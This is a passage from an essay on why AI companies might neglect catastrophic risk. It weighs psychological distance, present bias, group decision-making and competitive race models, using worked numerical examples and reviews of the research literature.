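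The early pledge would probably be a broad statement of principle, with little detail about who measures the danger, how long the pause lasts or who pays for the idle chips. Like the people who planned an 81.5-hour week, the managers might also promise investors a steady flow of new models over the same period without noticing the conflict.

Companies would neglect long-term risks mainly when making decisions about the present. A safety test due this week is near, so its drawbacks are vivid, even if the harm it might prevent is decades away. A company could sincerely support strict safeguards for 2031 and still skip a test this week. Trope and Liberman described something similar in people who consider hiking part of who they are, constantly plan to go, and never do.

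Neglect therefore may not fade as a danger gets closer. The danger becomes more concrete, but so do the drawbacks of the precaution, and we can't tell from the theory which change will matter more.

Companies' revisions of real pledges do not alone support the theory, since present bias or a rival's progress could also have caused them. Trope and Liberman tried to rule out impatience, for example by offering people a choice between a radio with good sound and a poor clock and one with poor sound and a good clock. People preferred good sound more strongly when choosing for the distant future. Because the buyer gets the sound and the clock at the same time, impatience cannot explain the difference.

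### A test with 11,775 people

All these predictions depend on distance making people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested this in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions, and published the results in April 2026. They registered their main analyses before collecting data.

Two of their four experiments repeated earlier ones. The experiment on time used the 1998 choice task but left out the written descriptions. The experiment on space repeated a 2006 study in which students in New York imagined moving to an apartment either about 3 miles or about 3,000 miles away. The other two kinds of distance had no suitable original experiment, so the researchers adapted the same method. For social distance, participants imagined the activities being done by somebody who either did or did not resemble them in age, gender, education and interests. For likelihood,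 they imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance.

In the table, a positive effect means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | 2026 effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow, next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
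| Space | own city, distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | similar person, dissimilar person | no direct original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | no direct original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. An effect as large as the original would have made a difference of nearly four descriptions. With an effect size of 0.08, a random person from the next-year group outscores a random person from the tomorrow group only about 52% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found the effect clearly in five of the 19 activities and found the opposite in another five.

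Earlier experiments were far too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The typical one had 70 participants, but a study would need almost 5,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is this small, many of the earlier positive results were probably due to chance and selective publication.

The social effect was larger but the opposite of what was predicted, with people choosing more abstract descriptions for the person who resembled them. The questionnaire seems to have caused this. A separate group, asked to compare the descriptions, rated the abstract ones as more positive, by 0.75 standard deviations on average. Participants apparently chose abstract descriptions for somebody like themselves because those tended to be more flattering. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each description sounded, the social effect was 0.006, or practically zero.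 The same adjustment increased the effect of time to 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.19, so time may well have a real but very small effect.

### The argument over the replication

Defenders of the theory responded in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication fell short of the field's standards. It says that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they had to read, and some translations lost the meaning of the original materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. Its reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both show an effect of time on abstraction.

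Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper addresses several of these points. They asked participants to recall what the instructions told them to imagine, and 17% got it wrong (21.5% in the experiment on time). With these people excluded, the effect of time was still 0.08, but the confidence interval just included zero.

Inattention on that scale could not have hidden an effect as large as the original. If 21.5% of participants ignored the instructions and the rest showed an effect of 0.92, the average would still be about 0.72. Inattention alone could reduce it to 0.08 only if more than nine in ten participants ignored the instructions. A single recall question may miss some careless participants, but probably not that many.

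Poor translation is also an unconvincing explanation, because it should have made the results vary by language. The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce, and the researchers found no sign that country or language mattered.

The commentary makes a better point about how the researchers checked that "next year" felt distant. They asked people who had taken part in one of the other three experiments how far away it felt, so that the answers would not depend on memory. Those people rated next year as much further away than tomorrow (d = 0.98). But someone can agree that next year is far away and still not think about it while choosing between descriptions of brushing their teeth. The 1998 experiment had the same weakness because it used nearly the same instructions.

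The choice of questionnaire is also disputable. It does respond to abstract thinking, since scores changed by 1.42 standard deviations when researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, but it measures only whether people think about why or how they do something. The theory also predicts, for example, that people will sort objects into broader categories when an event is distant, which the replication did not test. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also discusses the design and measurement but recommends gradually revising the theory as evidence accumulates rather than declaring it a success or a failure.

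Both sides have found that time has some effect in the predicted direction, so they disagree mostly about how large it is and when it appears. The wider evidence suggests that it is small. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues reviewed the published experiments and found a medium-sized effect, but Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of the same data that corrected for publication bias and found an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero.

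*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate.

Some evidence still links the future with abstraction. In *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023), people sorted words by pressing keys. They responded faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns, and words about the present with concrete ones. This pattern largely disappeared for words about the past, although under the theory any distance in time should have the effect. A mental association between words also doesn't show that people make plans differently.

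### What is still usable

The replication did not test whether distance makes people choose what is desirable over what is feasible. The results on course assignments, planned hours and bets could therefore hold even if the theory explains them wrongly. But they come from the same literature that did badly in the audit. And if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstraction cannot easily explain large changes in what they choose.

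The claim that values matter more at a distance also has mixed support. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly and good deeds more favorably when the acts were distant. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four replication studies, two of which varied distance in time and found no systematic effect. This weakens the case that a company would make a more principled pledge just because the date was far away.

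The theory is most useful for identifying a pattern to look for in AI developers, who may make generous pledges with few practical details and then pay more attention to costs as the date approaches. It is much less useful for explaining that pattern. Managers may be vague about the risks of 2045 because nobody knows what AI systems will look like by then, and they may worry more about costs later because the costs have risen. The experiments gave people the same information about near and distant events, but companies almost never have the same information about both.

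A company could test the theory's practical claim without measuring abstraction by giving two groups of managers the same description of a dangerous model and the same estimate of the revenue a six-month pause would cost. One group would decide whether to start the pause next month, and the other whether to commit irrevocably to starting it in three years. If the second group were much more willing to pause and gave the lost revenue less weight when explaining its choice, distance would matter to decisions about AI risk, though the experiment would have to separate this effect from present bias.

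## Present bias: putting off costs that fall today

People with present bias give extra weight to whatever happens today. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, the seven hours fall today, so most people would be tempted to wait, even though they have learned nothing new and waiting means an extra hour of work.

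Managers could treat precautions the same way. They might sincerely plan to run a safety test next month and then, when next month comes, put it off until the month after. Unlike people who are tunnelling, they have the test in mind the whole time.

### The beta-delta model

Economists usually describe present bias with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. At any moment, a person values a series of good and bad experiences at

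U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value of what happens now, u₁ the value of what happens one period later, and so on. A period can be a day, a month or a year. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience, and each period of delay multiplies the value by δ. Beta (β) represents present bias, and it multiplies every future value once, however long the delay. The present therefore has a weight of 1, and period t has a weight of βδᵗ. A β of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean a stronger bias.

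A person can be very impatient without being present-biased. A woman with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5 per year counts year five half as much as year four, both today and when year four arrives. She cares little about the future but keeps to her plans. Cheung (2024) explains this time consistency as having preferences that do not change merely because time passes. A man with a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.9 today counts year five 0.9 times as much as year four. When year four arrives, he counts year five only 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 times as much, so he may abandon a plan he was happy with before.

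Steady impatience also cannot explain more than a slight reluctance to act today. In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin considered someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If that rate were steady, the person would value an experience today about 40 times as much as the same experience a year from now (0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026), and nobody is that impatient. O'Donoghue and Rabin concluded that any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is evidence of present bias.

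The formula also helps separate present bias from psychological distance in the proposed experiment on pausing development. The pause next month and the one in three years are both in the future, so β shrinks the costs and benefits of both by the same fraction. If managers are much more willing to accept the later pause, this form of present bias doesn't explain the difference.

### A test that never happens

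A safety test would cost a hypothetical AI company 10 in the month it runs the test. Testing this month would bring a later benefit of 12, and each month's delay cuts that benefit by 1 because faults get harder to fix. Setting δ to 1 keeps ordinary impatience out of the example. Without present bias, managers would run the test immediately, for a net gain of 2.

The table shows how the choice looks to managers with present bias, for two values of β taken from experiments.

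| | β = 0.75 | β = 0.938 |
|---|---|---|
| Test this month | −10 + 0.75 × 12 = −1 | −10 + 0.938 × 12 = 1.26 |
| Test next month | 0.75 × (11 − 10) = 0.75 | 0.938 × (11 − 10) = 0.94 |

With the weaker bias (0.938), managers run the test at once. With the stronger bias, testing now seems worse than not testing at all, but testing next month seems worthwhile, so they wait. A month later the benefit has fallen to 11, and testing immediately is worth −10 + 0.75 × 11 = −1.75, so they put it off again. By the third month the benefit is no larger than the cost, and there is no reason left to run the test. The company has lost a test worth 2, though nobody ever decided against running it.

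If the test costs managers c and each month of delay loses them d, they prefer to run it next month rather than this month whenever d is less than c(1 − β)/β. With a cost of 10, that limit is 3.33 when β is 0.75 and 0.66 when β is 0.938. Delay in the example loses 1 a month, so managers prefer to wait at the lower β but not at the higher one.

This condition does not depend on the total benefit. Suppose the test would bring 100 instead of 12, and the benefit still falls by 1 with each month of delay. With a β of 0.75, testing now is worth −10 + 75 = 65, and testing next month is worth 0.75 × (99 − 10) = 66.75. Managers therefore wait, even though the benefit is ten times the cost. If they keep believing that they will test next month, they will still be putting it off five years later, when the benefit has dropped to 40.

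### Knowing one's own bias

Managers can only go on like that for five years if they fail to learn from the previous delays. O'Donoghue and Rabin called people "naive" if they expect to behave well in the future and "sophisticated" if they correctly foresee that they will not. Sophisticated managers know that next month's decision will look just like this month's. For the test worth 100, any delay makes the cost feel 2.5 smaller (7.5 instead of 10), but each month of waiting also removes 0.75 of felt benefit, so they would accept a delay of three months at most. This matches a general result in the 1999 paper: when the cost of acting comes first, even a slight bias can do great harm to naive people but does little harm to sophisticated people.

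Sophisticated managers drop the smaller test despite their foresight, because they compare testing now, which feels like −1, with never testing, which is worth 0. They would sign a binding rule to test next month, because that feels worth 0.75. Naive managers would see no need for the rule, so economists often treat demand for commitment devices as a sign of sophistication.

When the reward comes before the cost, foreseeing one's own present bias can make its effects worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagined someone with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays, when the films will be worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. An unbiased person waits for the last and best film. A person with a β of 0.5 counts any later film at half its value. If they are naive about this bias, they plan to wait for the last film but give in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated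 person with the same bias foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. Because they foresee that too, on the first Saturday they compare 3 now with half of 5 and choose the worst film of the four.

Releasing an AI model is more like using the coupon than running the test, because the attention and first sales come quickly, while another month's work would make the model safer. Managers who expect to give in next month have less reason to hold out this month. They could easily mistake this for pressure from a rival, because both make waiting seem pointless.

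The evidence suggests that most people are largely unaware of their own present bias. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also predicted their own later choices, and the predictions implied that they understood only 9–18% of their bias.

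In a similar experiment, Fedyk, an economist at Harvard, asked people to predict their own behaviour and the average behaviour of other participants. Participants showed almost no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in others. If people at AI companies are similar, a safety team may be right to doubt the product team's promise to test next month, while trusting its own promises too much.

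### How strong is the bias?

The two values of β in the table come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which combined 86 studies. It estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume, such as food.

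The estimates of β have moved towards 1 as researchers have collected more of them. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), covered 62 papers and put β at 0.82 for money and 0.66 for non-monetary rewards. Selective reporting was part of the problem, because results that show the expected bias are more likely to be published. Correcting for it raised the 2021 estimate for money to 0.87. The 2025 figure for money is also corrected, but the researchers found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards.

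Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, were more doubtful about effort. They analysed 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. The less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, which suggests selective reporting, because they would scatter evenly around the more precise ones if researchers reported everything. Imai and colleagues judged this selective reporting to be modest overall but stronger in studies of effort. After correcting for it, they put β close to 1 for money and at 0.90 to 0.93 for effort. The range for effort is uncertain because it is based on 24 estimates from nine studies, and one of the three correction methods gave 0.99, or almost no bias.

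Much of what a safety test requires is effort, so a β of 0.75 probably overstates the present bias that applies to it. In the worked example, a manager tests now if β is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and waits if it is below. That threshold is within Imai and colleagues' range for effort, so the experiments can't show whether a typical manager would run this test on time.

Studies that use money find weaker present bias because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin explained in 2015, the bias applies to experiences, and people can receive money today and spend it next year. When a company pays for a test out of its reserves, people may not feel the loss that day, but a manager does feel a tense meeting with the chief executive or the disappointment of missing a launch. If present bias affects AI companies, it should therefore delay precautions that are unpleasant for the people who decide on them, even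 cheap ones, more than precautions that are only expensive.

The example also treats "now" as lasting a month, which is almost certainly too long. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of only a few hours reduced the bias substantially. Suppose the managers can start the test on any day, and each day's delay loses one-thirtieth of a unit. With the mild β of 0.938, testing today is still worth 1.26, but testing tomorrow is worth 0.938 × 1.967 = 1.84, so now they wait as well. If they are naive, they keep waiting until the test is no longer worthwhile. A mild bias could therefore do a lot of damage when people can put work off from day to day. A company that decides at a monthly meeting and sticks to its decision has far fewer chances to put the work off.

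Some researchers doubt that present bias explains these changes of mind. If it did, people who had chosen a larger, later reward would tend to switch to a smaller, earlier one as the earlier one drew near. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) reports studies that followed people over time and found that they switched in both directions equally often. Reddinger (2025) points out that something can always go wrong before a delayed reward arrives, so a preference for certainty looks like a preference for the present. That could easily apply to a safety test, since the cost is certain and the benefit depends on the test finding something. Laibson himself, writing with Ericson (2018), has proposed the broader term "present-focused preferences" for theories in which people favour the present, including some in which their choices stay consistent over time.

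Bisin and Hyndman (2019) noted that delaying a task may also be the best strategy when the effort it requires changes over time. If managers keep postponing a test to a quieter month, the delay is more likely to reflect present bias if each new month is as busy as the last.

### Two years away or twenty

Present bias is a poor explanation for indifference to remote catastrophe, because β discounts all future losses equally, however remote they are. With a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1, a loss of 100 counts as 75 whether it comes in two years or twenty. With a δ of 0.95, the two losses count as about 68 and 27, but the difference comes entirely from δ. Steady impatience, meaning a low δ, can make people nearly indifferent to the distant future. Someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.8 per year gives a harm twenty years away about 1% of its full weight. But that person's preferences are consistent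 over time, so they are making no mistake by the standard of their earlier plans.

A bias of the size found in experiments also rarely makes a good precaution seem not worth taking. In an earlier example, a company could spend $5 billion on testing worth $20 billion to its owners. Managers with a β of 0.75 would value that benefit at $15 billion, still three times the cost. They would reject the testing outright only if their β were below 0.25. But with a β of 0.75, they would put it off for a month if the delay lost less than about $1.7 billion of the benefit.

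Present bias better explains work that managers keep rescheduling than work that nobody ever planned. Repeated delay can do as much harm as never planning the work. Research on controlling a future AI system may take ten years, and a team that keeps postponing the start to "next quarter" for five years has used up half that time. But a present-biased company's records would include a list of safety projects whose dates kept moving, whereas an indifferent company would have no such list.

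### Patient people in an impatient group

A company can show present bias even if nobody in it has the bias. For example, a board could have two members with equal influence. The patient member has a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the impatient member has one of 0.5, and both have a β of 1. If the board maximises the average of their valuations, it gives a weight of 1 to the present, (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 to next year, and (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 to the year after.

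The board can take a gain of 10 now or 13.5 in a year. It takes the 10, because 13.5 × 0.70 is only 9.45. If both gains are a year further away, the 10 is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7.00 and the 13.5 is worth 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so the board plans to wait for the 13.5. If it reconsiders when the year is up, it will take the 10.

Each member's preference stays the same, but its strength depends on how far off the dates are. When the 10 is available now, the impatient member values taking it 3.25 more than waiting, while the patient member values waiting 2.15 more than taking it. When both dates are a year further off, these differences shrink to about 1.63 and 1.94, so the patient member now has the stronger preference. The impatient member cares so little about distant years that the patient member decides most questions about them.

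Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that present bias arises in any group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' valuations, provided at least two members with different discount factors have some weight. The theorem assumes that all members share the same stream of outcomes and get the same value from an outcome when it occurs. A second theorem covers many other ways of combining preferences and allows members to value outcomes differently. It shows that if discount factors differ, a smooth collective valuation that respects unanimous preferences can be time consistent only by following one member, or members who share a discount factor. The result needs more than two periods, because two are too few for plans to conflict.

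Voting does not solve the problem either. Suppose three members vote on how to spread benefits over three years. One cares only about the first year, one values each year half as much as the year before, and one values all years equally. Plan A gives 10, 10 and 10, plan B gives 11, 4 and 16, and plan C gives 12, 4 and 13. One majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers A to C. The outcome depends on which vote comes last, so whoever sets the order of the votes can control the result.

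Millner (2018) objected that this kind of argument confuses time consistency with other properties, such as valuing future plans in the same way whatever the date. A group that gives up this property can keep to its plans. In the two-member example, the board could go on using the weights it had at the start, which would give the patient member about 64% of the influence after a year (0.9 out of 1.4) and more each year after that. In practice, few boards have a rule that steadily transfers power to their most patient members.

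In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv also report an experiment in which sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices that determined what others earned. One choice was between giving two group members 105 cents each and giving them 32 and 144 cents. These were the values of an immediate payment and a larger delayed one to members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. The matching choice delayed both payments by one more period, which changed the options to 21 and 95 cents or 6 and 130 cents. A third member got 80 cents either way. More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second.

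Across all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. Participants didn't have to wait for anything, so their own impatience could not have caused the result. But the design was also limited because each participant decided alone and had nothing at stake, whereas members of real committees bargain and care about the outcome.

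Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two days a week apart. The workers chose first a week ahead and then again on the earlier of the two days, making some decisions alone and others jointly in randomly formed pairs. When choosing on the day itself, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to that day than they had a week before, and pairs assigned about 13% fewer. A pair's bias depended mostly on its more present-biased member. Chaudhry and Hussain noted that earlier studies, which used money and naturally formed groups, had found that groups were less present-biased than individuals.

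A pair of health workers differs from a board of directors, but the result makes it harder to assume that a group will cancel out its members' biases. At an AI company, an investor who wants to cash out soon and a founder who plans decades ahead could agree on a strict safety plan for 2029 and then abandon it when that year arrives, even if neither is present-biased. If interviews showed that each still wanted in 2029 what they had wanted at the start, the reversal would have come from how the company combined their preferences.

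## Explanations that need no bias

Competing with a rival for the rewards of being first can be enough to make a company neglect catastrophic risk, even when everyone in it is patient, pays full attention to the danger and agrees about how large it is.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies are building AI systems for a market worth 100. Each can test its system fully, or cut testing short to release sooner. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one cuts testing short, it wins the whole market. If one or both cut testing short, there is a 10% chance of disaster, in which case neither company gets any of the market, each loses 100, and the world loses 10,000.

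A company that cuts alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Its rival has no chance of the prize and a 10% chance of losing 100, so it can expect −10. If both cut, each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35.

| What a company can expect | If its rival tests fully | If its rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| From testing fully | 50 | −10 |
| From cutting | 80 | 35 |

Cutting is better whatever the rival does. If the rival tests, cutting yields 80 rather than 50, and if the rival cuts, cutting yields 35 rather than −10. The rival faces the same figures, so both cut and get 35, although each would have had 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to real AI developers.

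Both companies know the odds, give their own losses full weight and do not discount the future. Even so, a delay before the disaster would make cutting more attractive to them. If the disaster came years after the release, a company that cut alone would already have collected the prize, so its expected payoff would be 100 − 10 = 90.

The table leaves out the world's loss of 10,000 because the companies don't bear it. When both cut, they lose 30 between them compared with testing, while the world's expected loss is 1,000. That externality makes the outcome terrible for everyone else, but the companies cut because of the contest. If a contract guaranteed each of them half the market, a company that cut alone could expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 instead of 50, so both would test.

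The result also depends on how likely the disaster is. If its probability is p, a company that cuts testing while its rival tests can expect 100 − 200p, which is more than the 50 it would get by testing only if p is below 25%. Above that, each company would rather test if it expects its rival to test. It would still cut testing if it expected its rival to, because the danger would exist either way and testing would only give up the prize.

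*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker race, in which a catastrophe harms every player equally. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, so its size doesn't affect the decision. In the two-company example, this happens only if the rival is going to cut. So people who are sure that somebody else will build dangerous AI have much less reason to hold back than people who think their restraint might matter.

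### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI, in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning.

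The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ. But its own victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε times its 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams.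 The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between them. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

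In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, so strong teams can afford to be careful and weak teams gamble. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

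Extra teams usually add danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team in a bigger field is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory riskier. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

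Knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk in every row of the table, though which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the level of enmity. A higher μ lowers the risk with either kind of knowledge or none, because teams gain less by cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, teams take no precautions.

In the model, enmity is high when a team puts a low value on a rival's success. A team may do this without ill will, because it sincerely believes the rival would use powerful AI badly. Well-meaning teams that distrust each other can therefore be as dangerous as greedy ones.

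### What later models changed

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications in their model. For example, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and teams jump straight to the equilibrium instead of responding to each other over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) pointed out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. The model has only one prize and treats safety purely as a handicap, whereas real customers may pay more for a system they can trust.

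*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Teams earn money from products each round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team earns nothing from a round in which it is caught. If an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, it gets 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of being caught is enough to cancel that advantage, leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize. So the incentive to cut corners can be quite fragile when earnings come early and cheating is easy to spot.

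Other researchers turned the race into a game for experiments, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes its rules. In each round, a company either pays a fee to work safely and moves forward one step, or works unsafely and moves 1.5 steps. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ends, the leader wins a prize of 100. Unsafe steps raise a company's risk of a setback, which wipes out only that company's earnings.

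Companies can have an incentive to work unsafely even when doing so harms no one else. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculated what happens if each company either always works safely or never does. Two safe companies earn 59 each, but an unsafe company with a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback. Working unsafely therefore pays until the maximum risk of a setback reaches about 51.5%. Between that and 92.1%, two companies that both work safely, or both work unsafely, would have no reason to change. In the experiment, falling behind led players to take more unsafe steps. This fits a race incentive, but it would also fit scarcity if players felt short of time.

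Companies in a real race can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

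Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is easier to sustain when companies are more patient, meaning they have a lower discount rate. This makes it harder to separate impatience from rivalry as explanations. Impatient managers could cause an unrestrained race between companies that would otherwise have paced themselves, and each company could then truthfully say that it was responding to its rival.

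The later model's result on information seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to punish a rival for cutting corners. The later model is closer to the AI industry, where companies release new systems every few months.

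Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effects of the contest between labs from those of the externality. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs take 18 months to get through it, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen only to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The labs are patient and discount the future at only about 3% a year.

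In Gan's calculations, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between those two chances of catastrophe. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes less of the gap, and its average share over both orders is 65%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

Gan's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083, but discounting and the externality together can explain forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075. The contest has to explain the rest, so assuming that speed largely guarantees that the contest looks important. If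 the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose that speed.

### Belief, selection and motivated reasoning

Models of this kind treat each company's estimate of the danger as given, but the people who run AI companies may have reached their estimates in very different ways. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argued that these people know about the risk, since they have spoken about it so often. He suggested that they think somebody else will build the technology anyway, want their own company to be first for humanity's sake, are confident they can handle it, and respond to market incentives.

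Some people sincerely believe that the risk is low. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, said in a debate on extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" (quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*). The belief may be wrong, but people can hold it without present bias or inattention.

Others believe that the risk is serious and that a careful company should therefore lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety. He gave the reasoning behind this aim in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the danger from AI depends on how people build it and is not a fixed chance of disaster.

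This is a reasonable argument if the careful company reduces the danger by more than its entry adds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when μ and enmity are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. The model doesn't allow for one team making its rivals more careful by example, which is what Amodei hopes for. But the same belief can also create more competitors, as Häggström's account of the industry suggests. Distrust of DeepMind (now part of Google) helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

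Selection could make an industry optimistic even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose the chance that a new AI company would cause a catastrophe is 20%, and seven equally careful people estimate it at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. Their average estimate is correct, but if only those whose estimates are 10% or less start companies, the founders' average is 7.5%. Resignations can strengthen the effect by removing the staff who worry most.

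In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people who truly understood the threat did not start AI companies. They spoke to many of the founders beforehand, but the claim is still their interpretation of what other people understood. Low estimates of the danger also cannot be the only reason founders went ahead, since Sam Altman wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Amodei estimates the danger at 10% to 25%. If selection shaped the industry, it probably favoured people who were confident their own company could manage the risk.

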